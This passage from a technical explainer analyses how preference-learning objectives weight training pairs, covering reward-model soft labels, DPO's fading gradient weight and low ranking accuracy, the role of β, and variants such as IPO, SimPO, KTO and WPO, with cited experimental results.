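If 60 percent of raters prefer the first response, the weight is zero at m = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Treating each of ten raters' votes as its own example gives the same result. At this margin, the six majority votes each have a weight of 0.4 and the four minority votes each have a weight of 0.6, so the two groups total 2.4 in opposite directions and cancel. Below this margin the majority votes have the larger total weight, and above it the minority votes do. A majority-vote label discards the four minority votes, so training keeps increasing the margin without limit.

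| Margin | Hard label (t = 1) | Label smoothing (t = 0.9) | 60 percent agreement (t = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.598 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | −0.382 |

Negative values mean that training reduces the margin. Label smoothing uses the same soft target for every pair, whether or not the raters disagreed. It shrinks updates by a fixed amount only up to a margin of 2.2, although Xie and colleagues describe it as doing so for every update. Above 2.2, the smoothed update points in the opposite direction to the ordinary one, and by a margin of 4 it is more than four times as strong.

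Developers can include stated preference strength in the loss in several ways. One is to translate "slightly better" into a soft target such as 0.6, which creates a zero point as above. Another is to replace m with m − δ, where δ is larger for stronger preferences. The weight becomes σ(δ − m), so the curve shifts to the right but never reaches zero. A third is to multiply the loss by the strength, which rescales the curve without changing its shape. Xie and colleagues tried the last two methods on Unified-Feedback, using differences in ratings as the strength. Shifting the curve lowered Reasoning accuracy for both base models, and rescaling it raised accuracy for both.

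### Do soft labels help in practice?

The zero point above assumes that each pair's margin can move independently. In a network, pairs share parameters, so the margin on a disputed pair also depends on what the model learned from other pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predicted similar margins for pairs that raters disagreed on and pairs that they agreed on. This was true even when each rater's label was a separate training example, although the calculation above implies smaller margins for disputed pairs.

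*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested soft labels on MultiPref, a dataset with four ratings per pair. Converting agreement between the ratings into target probabilities improved accuracy by 0.2 points on held-out MultiPref pairs and 0.5 points on an outside benchmark, but neither gain was statistically significant over 30 seeds. The paper's own method uses agreement only to rank the pairs, and trains the model to give larger margins to pairs with more agreement. This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 52.6 to 55.6. Agreement therefore contains useful information, but its exact value may be a poor training target.

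Using raters' own reports of how strongly they preferred a response helped less, giving a score of 53.2 on the same benchmark. An audit of the HelpSteer3 dataset in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) may explain why. When all but one of the raters agreed on the better response, the remaining rater was only 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree with them if they had stated stronger preferences.

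Soft labels can change the size of the rewards without changing their order. Lin and colleagues used targets between 0.905 and 0.995, and accuracy stayed within one point of the hard-label models, even when they shuffled the targets among the pairs. The average margin fell to about 90 percent of the hard-label margin with the original targets and 82 percent with the shuffled ones. These targets were mild and came from a statistical model rather than from raters' votes. Even for the softest target, the gradient reverses only above a margin of 2.25, well above the hard-label models' average of about 1.5, so many pairs probably never reached that point.

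The evidence on label smoothing is inconsistent. Xie and colleagues found that label smoothing lowered gemma-2b-it's Reasoning accuracy from 75.4 to 72.3 percent. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), it raised the same base model's accuracy from 59.3 to 72.4 percent. The smoothed models score almost the same, so the results differ mainly in how well the ordinary loss performs.

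### A defect or a guard against noise?

Two responses can have similar representations because they are near-duplicates, in which case the label may be close to random, or because they differ in one decisive detail that barely affects the representations. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both cases and argue that the second is more common in their data, which is mostly curated and excludes pairs with identical ratings. They warn that NormBT could amplify noise in less carefully filtered datasets.

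There is a good argument for weak updates on similar responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that raters are more accurate when responses differ more in quality, and shows that two answers to the same prompt tend to differ less than answers to different prompts. If small distances between responses usually meant small differences in quality, weak updates would limit the effect of the least reliable labels.

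But distance in the network's representation is a poor measure of difference in quality. The two programs in the earlier example are close together, yet running them shows which one works. Two equally good essays in different styles may be far apart, and the ordinary loss can then make a large update from a nearly arbitrary label. The small updates for close pairs therefore weaken some of the most reliable labels without reducing the influence of many ambiguous pairs. This is a defect for code and mathematics with checked answers, but for near-duplicate chat responses that one person compared, it may be useful protection against unreliable labels, which NormBT would remove.

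Developers can guard against bad labels more directly by assuming that raters sometimes answer at random. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of 10 percent in 2017. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of any label never falls below 5 percent, so a label that strongly contradicts the model is probably a random answer and gets little weight. The weight peaks at about 0.63 near a margin of −1.5 and falls to 0.04 at −6, where the ordinary loss gives 0.998. This limits the effect of extreme label errors wherever the two representations lie, but it also slows the correction of a model that is confidently wrong.

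In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) change the model's representation instead of the weight on each comparison. They suspect that chosen and rejected labels alone don't teach a model to distinguish fine differences in quality, so they add a second head that predicts separate scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Both heads are trained on the same network. If the extra scores teach the network to separate working code from broken code, the distance between their representations grows, and the ordinary preference loss can then correct the pair's ranking faster.

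## Why does DPO press on wrong pairs and yet rarely correct them?

In DPO, the margin is the difference between two implicit rewards. Write π(w) and π(l) for the probabilities that the current model gives the chosen and rejected responses, and π_ref for the reference model's. The margin is then:

m = β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The reference probabilities never change, so the gradient of the margin is β times the difference between the gradients of log π(w) and log π(l). Multiplying it by the slope of the logistic loss, −σ(−m), gives the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues report:

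∇L = −β × σ(−m) × (∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l))

DPO weights each example by σ(−m), as in a reward model. A step on a pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, although both can fall.

The reference model appears in this gradient only inside the weight. DPO limits the model's drift from its starting point by giving less weight to pairs whose margins have already grown, with no separate term that pulls the model back.

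### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight and trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. In the samples in their paper's appendix, each summary starts with a few words and then repeats "when" over and over. Rafailov and colleagues blame the unlimited pressure on rejected responses. The formula supports this explanation, because a log-probability has no lower bound and the unweighted loss can always fall further by making a rejected response even less likely. Under DPO, the weight on a pair falls below 1 percent once its margin reaches 5.

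Taking out the weight in this test also takes out the reference model. The test is good evidence that the push has to fade somehow, but it doesn't show that the logistic curve is the right way for it to fade.

### Two ways for a pair to be wrong

Let the gap Δ be log π(w) − log π(l), measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A gap of −3 nats means that the model finds the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. The margin is then:

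m = β(Δ − Δ_ref)

A pair can be wrong in its margin or in its gap. The margin is negative if the model gives the rejected response a higher probability, relative to the chosen one, than the reference model does. The gap is negative if the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. In this section, "misranked" always means that the gap is negative. The weight depends on the margin, so it can be low on a misranked pair and high on a correctly ranked one. The table uses β = 1, and its third row is an example from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

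| Reference gap | Current gap | Margin | Example weight | More likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | 0 | 0.50 | Rejected |
| +3 | +3 | 0 | 0.50 | Chosen |
| −3 | −1 | +2 | 0.12 | Rejected |
| +3 | +1 | −2 | 0.88 | Chosen |

The first two rows describe the first step, when every pair has a weight of one half, however badly the model misranks it. In the third row, training has moved the pair in the right direction and its weight has dropped to 0.12, but the model still ranks the wrong response higher. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. The pair in the last row has seven times as much weight, although the model ranks it correctly.

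### How rarely the ranking changes

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It covers well-known tuned models, including Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, and Zephyr and Tulu 2, both trained with DPO. On most common preference datasets, ranking accuracy was below 60 percent. On a set of pairs with several human votes each, the tuned models ranked 40 to 42 percent correctly, or 53 to 54 percent after adjusting for response length.

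DPO hardly changed these figures. On test pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, Zephyr ranked 46.2 percent correctly before DPO and 46.5 percent after it, and Tulu 2 went from 46.7 to 46.1 percent. The developers may have trained on quite different pairs, though, so these comparisons can't show how DPO affects the pairs it trains on.

Chen and colleagues therefore ran DPO on the Anthropic data with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each. They followed 1,000 training pairs and recorded which ones changed order. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily. Yet at the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop training, the model had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it misranked at the start. Most of the improvement came from wider margins on pairs it already ranked correctly.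 Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

### The weight when the ranking flips

Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, so that Δ_ref = −c. The ranking flips when the current gap reaches zero. At that moment the margin is β(0 + c) = βc, and the weight is:

w = σ(−βc)

With c = 50 and β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' default, the margin at the flip is 5 and the weight is 0.7 percent. The weight started at 50 percent, so the pair loses nearly all of it before the model changes its preference.

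Chen and colleagues prove the same condition in terms of the loss. The model ranks the pair correctly if and only if the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). In the example this threshold is 0.0067, about a hundredth of the starting loss of 0.69. The average loss can therefore fall a long way without the model correcting any pair of this kind.

We can calculate how long this takes for a single pair if we assume small steps of plain gradient descent and that the gap's sensitivity to the parameters stays constant. The gap grows at a rate proportional to βσ(−m), so the number of steps needed to reach a margin m is proportional to (m + e^m − 1)/β². *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) derives the same curve and points out that the margin eventually grows only with the logarithm of training time. In the 50-nat example, the second 25 nats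 take ten times as many steps as the first 25.

The next table compares two values of β at the same learning rate, with steps measured relative to the number needed to correct a 10-nat error at β = 0.1.

| Reference's error | Weight at flip, β = 0.1 | Steps, β = 0.1 | Weight at flip, β = 0.01 | Steps, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 0.27 | 1 | 0.48 | 7.5 |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 56 | 0.38 | 42 |
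| 100 nats | 0.00005 | 8,100 | 0.27 | 100 |

At β = 0.1, doubling the error from 50 to 100 nats multiplies the number of steps needed to correct it by about 145. No realistic training run would correct the larger error through this pair's own updates.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same region, where a model has improved on the reference but still prefers the rejected response, and says that training can become trapped there. "Trapped" is too strong for a single clean pair, because its weight never reaches zero and nothing special happens to it when the model's preference flips. The paper also describes the gradient as small from the outset when the reference is badly wrong, but the weight starts at one half for every pair and shrinks only as the pair improves.

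### Even a perfect optimiser would leave some errors

Slow training is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues also worked out where DPO and RLHF would end up with unlimited training and exact knowledge of human preferences. If a fraction α of raters prefer the chosen response, the ideal gap is:

Δ = Δ_ref + (1/β) log(α/(1 − α))

In the ideal solution, the ranking flips only if α, the share of raters who agree, exceeds σ(βc). For an error of c = 50 nats, that means 99.3 percent of raters at β = 0.1, but only 62 percent at β = 0.01. The largest share of raters who can dissent at β = 0.1 is therefore 0.7 percent, which is also the pair's weight at the flip. The two match because majority and minority votes balance there, as they do in a reward model.

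Yang and colleagues point out that RLHF can also leave pairs misranked. Its objective trades reward against distance from the reference model, so if the reference model gives a response a low enough probability, the optimal policy still ranks that response lower, even when its reward is higher. They regard this as a legitimate result for RLHF and a failure for DPO, whose users expect it to learn the preferences in the data. But both methods have the same ideal solution under the Bradley–Terry model, so neither objective guarantees that every ranking will be corrected.

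Wrong labels impose a similar limit. Xu and colleagues show that if a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the average margin stops growing once the gap has risen by (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε). With 5 percent of labels flipped and β = 0.1, that is 29 nats. After they fitted one parameter to a run with clean labels, the theory predicted the effect of noise to within 8 percent. The limit applies when what the model learns is shared across pairs, since a single pair with a single label has no opposing label to stop its margin from growing.

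By these formulas, the median ideal ranking accuracy over a range of β values was 93 to 99 percent for the models in the 2024 study, but the tuned models reached only 40 to 42 percent. The ideal figures are rough because each pair had at most four votes and Chen and colleagues had to treat unanimous votes as 99.9 percent agreement.

### Pairs that DPO pushes hard and still gets wrong

The fading weight can't explain every failure. Chen and colleagues list three training pairs that the reference model misranked by more than 400 nats. At the best checkpoint, the pairs' losses, averaged over three seeds, were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, all above the starting value of 0.69. Since the weight equals 1 − e^(−loss), these losses correspond to weights of roughly 0.95, 0.89 and 0.61.

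So DPO gave these pairs more weight than at the start, yet the model still favoured the rejected responses more than the reference had. This is most likely because updates from thousands of other pairs moved the shared parameters the other way. These cases show that a high weight doesn't guarantee progress, though three pairs are too few to show how common this is.

### What β does to the weights

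In the usual account, β controls how close the model stays to the reference, with smaller values allowing more movement. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates two effects that this account combines. β multiplies every pair's gradient, which acts like a change in the learning rate. It also sets how quickly the weight responds to a change in the gap, and so how widely the weights spread.

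If one pair's gap has risen by 20 nats since training began and another's has fallen by 20, their weights at β = 0.1 are 0.12 and 0.88, so the second counts more than seven times as much as the first. At β = 0.01 the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. With β this small, DPO weights nearly all pairs about equally until their gaps have moved by roughly 100 nats.

As β goes to zero, with the loss divided by β so that the gradient doesn't vanish, every weight approaches one half. This limit is the unweighted objective that produced the strings of "when". Kruzhilov also trained a model with it, and the run was less stable than any with a positive β. It still reached one of the lowest validation losses when he scored all the runs on a common scale, so the unweighted objective doesn't always cause collapse within a normal training run.

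The multiplying effect is easiest to see at the first step, where every weight is one half and the gradient should be exactly proportional to β. When Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference data with plain gradient descent, the ratio of the first gradient to β stayed constant to within about 2 percent across a twentyfold range of β.

The same runs contradict the usual account of β, in which a smaller value lets the model move further from the reference. Kruzhilov measured each trained model's distance from the reference by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. At β = 0.0005 the model hardly moved, because its gradients were too small. The divergence peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. He explains this with a rule that a pair stops moving once β times its weight falls below some threshold. If β is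 very small, the product is below the threshold from the start, and if β is large, the weight shrinks after a modest change in the gap. He estimated the threshold from the same sweep, so the good fit doesn't show that the rule can predict new results.

Reducing β therefore slows the correction of small errors and speeds up the correction of large ones. In the step counts above, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a 10-nat error take 7.5 times as long to correct, while a 100-nat error takes about an eightieth of the time. A lower β makes the gradient smaller at first but also makes it fade more slowly, and the slower fading outweighs the smaller start only when the error is large.

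Much of the slowdown disappears with AdamW, the optimiser that most developers use, because it divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a constant factor such as β largely cancels. Kruzhilov found that very small values of β still weakened training under AdamW, but the effect was clearer under ordinary gradient descent. His experiments fine-tuned a small set of added parameters in models of up to about 4 billion parameters, so these effects may appear at different values of β in larger models.

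Two DPO runs can also have the same loss and very different rankings, because the loss depends only on β times the change in the gap. A run with half the β and twice the learning rate of another can follow almost the same loss curve while its gaps change about twice as much. Comparing DPO losses to choose β therefore means comparing numbers on different scales. Kruzhilov trained such a pair of models on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses, with β at 0.01 and 0.02. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about 3, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, differed by about 14 percentage points.

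### Tests on newer models

The low ranking accuracies of 2024 also appeared beyond that generation of models. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO, and the final model ranked 55.9 percent of evaluation pairs correctly. They also measured a better reference model, already tuned with SimPO (a variant of DPO that uses the model's own probabilities without a reference), and it still misranked about 45 percent of the training pairs.

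Their own method gives the best test of whether the fading weight prevents corrections. It treats a negative reference gap as zero, so a misranked pair keeps a weight of at least one half until it flips, and it leaves all other pairs unchanged. In a single-run comparison with every other setting the same, the final ranking accuracy rose from 55.9 to 60.4 percent, and judges preferred the new model's answers to the original's 55.9 percent of the time. The fading weight was therefore preventing some corrections. But about 40 percent of pairs stayed misranked even with the higher weight, which suggests that fading isn't the main obstacle.

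The method also removes some protection against wrong labels. When a reference model disagrees strongly with a label, the label is sometimes wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their change could amplify such errors. FocalPO, another variant, does the opposite, giving more weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) reports more favourable results from training on ranked lists of responses instead of pairs. On Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, every ranked method it tests brought the model's ordering closer to the target ordering than it was before training. These results are consistent with the earlier findings, since an average correlation can rise while many pairs stay in the wrong order.

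### Is a flipped ranking worth having?

Chen and colleagues care about ranking accuracy because people sample text from the model's raw probabilities, not from its probabilities relative to a reference. But they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and the pairs with the largest errors show why. In one, a user says they will check a review site for a VPN service. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome". The reference model's log-probability for the short reply is 458 nats higher than for the long one.

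Most of that difference is due to length. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any particular long answer is improbable. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the answer has a log-probability of −21 nats, while a stock reply that the model gives once in a hundred times has a log-probability of −4.6 nats. So a model could give good long advice 99 times out of 100 and still misrank this pair.

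The opposite mistake is also possible. A model may comply with a dangerous request nearly every time and still rank a short, fixed refusal above any single harmful answer, because its compliance is spread over many wordings. Raw rankings are therefore most informative when the two responses have similar lengths. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens is a common adjustment, but Chen and colleagues point out that nobody samples from the adjusted probabilities, so it is unclear what that ranking means in practice.

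They also compared ranking accuracy with answer quality. During a DPO run with Pythia-2.8B, they had GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's responses against those of the reference model. Early in training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, as the parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though test loss was still improving.

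A second experiment multiplied the reference gap in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2, with 1 giving ordinary DPO. When the factor was 1.25 or more, ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together across the trained models. When the reference had less influence, the models moved further from it and the two measures stopped moving together. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing margins too far damages the general writing ability a model gains in pretraining. They tested only one small model, so the point at which the measures stop moving together could be quite different in other models.

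Similarly, in the newer work on ranked lists, a version of DPO improved the ordering of Llama 8B's responses, but the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's only 48.6 percent of the time.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an example of how this can happen with perfect labels and unlimited data. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and people slightly prefer A to B and strongly prefer both to C. The starting model only writes A or B, so all the preference pairs compare those two. Training can raise A relative to B, which lowers the DPO loss, while most of the probability moves to C. No pair contains C, so this shift doesn't affect any example's weight.

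## How do the variants of DPO move the weight?

DPO's weight is σ(−m) because DPO applies the logistic loss to the margin m, but other losses would also work. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat each preference pair as a yes-or-no classification problem, for which statisticians have devised many losses. They allow any convex function f of the margin that slopes downwards at zero, so that an undecided pair moves in the right direction. Leaving out the constant β, the example weight is:

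w = −f′(m)

The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so this weight never increases as the margin grows. A convex loss therefore can't give a confidently wrong pair less weight than a mildly wrong one. It can differ from DPO only in how fast the weight rises as pairs become more wrong and in how it weights pairs that the model already gets right. To give confident errors less weight than mild ones, a method needs a non-convex loss or a multiplier that depends on something other than the margin.

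The table shows how DPO and six variants, all described below, distribute weight across the four pairs used earlier. The percentages are weight shares, and p is σ(m).

| Objective | Example weight | Already learned (m = +4) | Undecided (m = 0) | Wrong (m = −2) | Confidently wrong (m = −6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 − p | 0.018 (1%) | 0.50 (21%) | 0.88 (37%) | 0.998 (42%) |
| SLiC | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 0 (0%) | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) |
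| IPO | 2(1 − m) | −6 (21%, reversed) | 2 (7%) | 6 (21%) | 14 (50%) |
| SimPO, offset 1.5 | σ(1.5 − m) | 0.076 (3%) | 0.82 (29%) | 0.97 (34%) | 0.999 (35%) |
| KTO | p(1 − p) | 0.018 (5%) | 0.25 (67%) | 0.10 (28%) | 0.002 (1%) |
| WPO | s(1 − p) | 0.018 (1%) | 0.50 (26%) | 0.88 (46%) | 0.50 (26%) |
| FocalPO | (1 − p)p^g(1 + g ln p) | 0.018 (1%) | 0.47 (27%) | 0.71 (41%) | 0.52 (30%) |

The shares are easier to compare across rows than the weights, because a change in the learning rate can offset a constant factor in the weights. The IPO shares ignore the sign of the weights. SimPO and KTO compute the margin differently from DPO, so their rows show the shape of the profile, not the weights the same four pairs would get in a real run. The WPO row assumes s is 0.5 for the last pair and 1 for the others, and the FocalPO row uses g = 0.05.

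### Stopping at a target, or turning back

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). A pair has full weight until its margin reaches 1, and none after that. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, presents IPO (identity preference optimization), which uses the squared loss (m − 1)². Its weight is proportional to the margin's distance from the target of 1 and changes sign when the margin exceeds 1. In the table, IPO lowers the margin of the already-learned pair as strongly as it raises the margin of the wrong pair.

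IPO was motivated by a worry about DPO's weight at large positive margins. If every rater agrees on a pair, that weight never quite reaches zero, and the margin can grow without limit. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes this as overfitting to the preferences at the expense of the penalty for leaving the reference model. With IPO, if a fraction α of raters prefer the first response, the majority and minority votes balance at a margin of 2α − 1. That margin is 0.2 for a 60 percent majority and 1 for a unanimous vote, compared with 0.41 and infinity for DPO. But according to the paper, IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both can still move far from the reference model's.

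In a small example from Tang and colleagues with deterministic preferences, losses whose weight falls to zero or changes sign kept the trained model near the reference, while the others tended towards always giving the same response.

A fixed target also limits how large an error training can correct. At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities is only 10 nats from the reference model's gap. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than IPO's target, a pair with zero IPO loss is still misranked. DPO would take a very long time to correct a 50-nat error, but IPO at this setting would stop 40 nats short, and its loss would penalise any further movement.

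The original SLiC avoids this problem because it has no reference model. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applied the hinge directly to the difference between the two log-probabilities, with a target of 1 nat, and added a supervised loss to keep the model close to its starting point. A pair therefore keeps its full weight until the chosen response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one.

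Zhao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Before preference training, a separate ranking model scored its summaries above the human-written ones 45 percent of the time. Training directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries raised this to 83 percent, but the summaries kept getting longer as training went on, and the researchers had to use the ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. When they sampled the pairs from the model itself and labelled them with the ranking model, training converged and the figure reached 86 percent. Using the ranking model for both the labels and the score inflates that figure, though human raters also preferred the resulting summaries.

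On the left-hand side, the convex losses differ even more. The hinge gives a tie and a confident error equal weight, while IPO gives the confident error seven times the weight of the tie. The exponential loss, also in the family, would give the pair at −6 a weight of 403, which is 98 percent of the total. Tang and colleagues also list the Savage loss, although it is not convex. Its weight is 2p(1 − p)², which has the same shape as the weight from squared error for image classifiers and peaks at p = ⅓.

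These differences may matter less in practice than they appear to in the table. Margins measured against a reference model start at zero, so each of these losses gives every pair equal weight at the start of training. Tang and colleagues compared the variants in a controlled test and on a summarisation task, and found that they performed similarly once each had a suitable β.

### SimPO and the offset

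SimPO drops the reference model and changes both the margin and the profile. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the reward of a response as β times its average log-probability per token. They then subtract a fixed offset γ from the margin, as some reward models do for strong preferences, so the weight is:

w = σ(γ − m)

With an offset of γ = 1.5, every weight in the table rises, but the shares of the total become more even. The confidently wrong pair's share drops from 42 to 35 percent, and the undecided pair's rises from 21 to 29 percent. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says that the offset reduces the high weights on wrong pairs, but it reduces only their shares.

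Real SimPO margins are probably less spread out than the four in the table, because at β = 2 a margin of −6 would mean that the rejected response's tokens were about 20 times as likely as the chosen one's, on a geometric average. SimPO's margin is zero when a pair's ranking by average log-probability flips, so its weight there is 0.82 for every pair, compared with 0.007 for DPO in the earlier example of a 50-nat error.

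Averaging over tokens also changes the direction of the gradient. DPO adds up the gradients of the tokens in a response, so long responses have larger gradients. SimPO divides each response's gradient by the number of tokens in the response. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 5, each token of the rejected response counts 40 times as much as each token of the chosen one.

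Meng and colleagues tested the two changes separately and also added each to DPO. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. The base setup starts from a lightly fine-tuned Mistral 7B and uses pairs written by other models. The instruct setup starts from an instruction-tuned Mistral and uses pairs sampled from that model.

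| Objective | Base setup | Instruct setup |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with offset | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| DPO with length averaging | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without offset | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length averaging | 11.9 | 19.1 |

The offset is the only change here that affects the weight profile alone. It improved SimPO by 4.7 points in one setup and 1.2 in the other, but it left DPO unchanged or made it worse. Meng and colleagues suggest that the reference model already gives DPO an offset for each pair. Length averaging mattered more for SimPO. Without it, SimPO lost about 10 and 13 points in the two setups, and its answers in the base setup were long and repetitive. So most of SimPO's advantage doesn't come from how it weights pairs.

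As the offset γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell.

### KTO and the pairs it gives up on

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) doesn't need pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. They took the idea from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Write r for the log of the current model's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the current model has moved from the reference model overall. For a desirable response, training raises:

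q = σ(β(r − z₀))

For an undesirable response, the sign inside the brackets flips. In both cases the slope, and so the weight, is proportional to q(1 − q), which peaks when the response's log-ratio equals z₀ and falls towards zero on both sides. This is the same profile as absolute error, which gives little weight to confident errors.

The KTO row in the table treats β(r − z₀) as the margin. If a pair's margin were split evenly between its two responses, one above z₀ and one below, the profile would be wider, with shares of 18, 42, 33 and 8 percent. The confidently wrong pair would still have the least weight.

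Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because a desirable response with a very low implicit reward may simply have the wrong label. They also warn that KTO may ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary, and so underfit complex preferences. They suggest a lower β and more epochs. A lower β would help because it gives more weight to responses far from z₀. At β = 0.1, a desirable response 60 nats below z₀ has a weight of 0.002, about one hundredth of the maximum of 0.25. At β = 0.01, its weight is 0.23.

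One of their ablations tests the profile almost directly. They replaced q with log q, which changes the weight from q(1 − q) to 1 − q, restoring full weight to confident errors. For a Mistral-based model trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 53.5 to 42.5 percent on GSM8K and from 52.6 to 43.2 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. With a constant weight, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 6.1 percent. The log version also has twice the weight at z₀, but their default optimiser, RMSProp, largely cancels constant factors. These results are fairly good evidence that reducing the weight of confident errors helped on that data.

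KTO doesn't necessarily produce better answers than DPO. In Meng and colleagues' tests, KTO preserved more of the models' mathematical ability than DPO in three of four setups but had a lower win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four. However, they searched learning rates only up to 10⁻⁶, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO.

KTO also has a constant multiplier for each label, which developers can use to balance the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 percent of the desirable examples and multiplied the weight of the rest by about 13. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still outperformed one trained with DPO.

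### WPO and text the model would actually write

The variants so far set the weight from a reward or a margin. WPO (weighted preference optimization) adds a multiplier that can differ between two pairs with the same margin. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) points out that most preference data comes from other models, so much of DPO's training may go to text that the model being trained would never produce. WPO multiplies each pair's loss by s, the product of two scores that measure how typical each response is of the current model.

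A response's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, each divided by the average probability of a token sampled at that position. Text that the model writes itself scores near 1, and unusual text scores lower. The software treats s as a constant when it takes the gradient, so the weight is s × σ(−m). In the table, a low score for one response reduces the confidently wrong pair's share of the total from 42 percent to 26 percent.

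Over five random seeds, WPO raised Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate from 20.6 to 24.4 percent and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 28.2 to 33.8 percent. The standard deviations were between 0.5 and 1.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. When some of the training responses came from the model itself, Llama's gain shrank to 1.6 points, as expected if the mismatch was the problem, but Mistral's stayed at about 4 points.

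Zhou and colleagues then used only one of the two scores at a time. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone was usually worse than plain DPO. Lowering the probability of bad answers the model is likely to give seems to matter most, and doing the same for answers it would never give is of little use.

WPO only roughly approximates training on the model's own output. A true correction would also divide by the probability that the original writer gave each response, which developers seldom know. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that WPO doesn't correctly adjust for the mismatch between the training responses and the model's own output, but finds that it consistently improves on DPO.

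The multiplier leaves the direction of each pair's update unchanged, so WPO shares some of DPO's weaknesses. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a speech generator to prefer real recordings to its own output. DPO and WPO both made the recordings less likely. When β fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the word error rate of the generated speech rose from 4.6 to 29.8 percent with DPO and from 4.8 to 25.6 percent with WPO. Two objectives that score the chosen and rejected responses separately stayed below 4 percent. These are single results from one model and one source of recordings.

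### Benchmarks disagree about the best profile

Comparisons between variants depend heavily on who trained the models. On Mistral 7B with UltraFeedback, Meng and colleagues measured a win rate of 11.8 percent for IPO and 15.1 percent for DPO. Zhou and colleagues used a similar starting model and the same dataset and benchmark, but found the reverse order, with 25.0 percent for IPO and 20.6 percent for DPO. In their results, IPO also scores slightly higher than WPO on its own.

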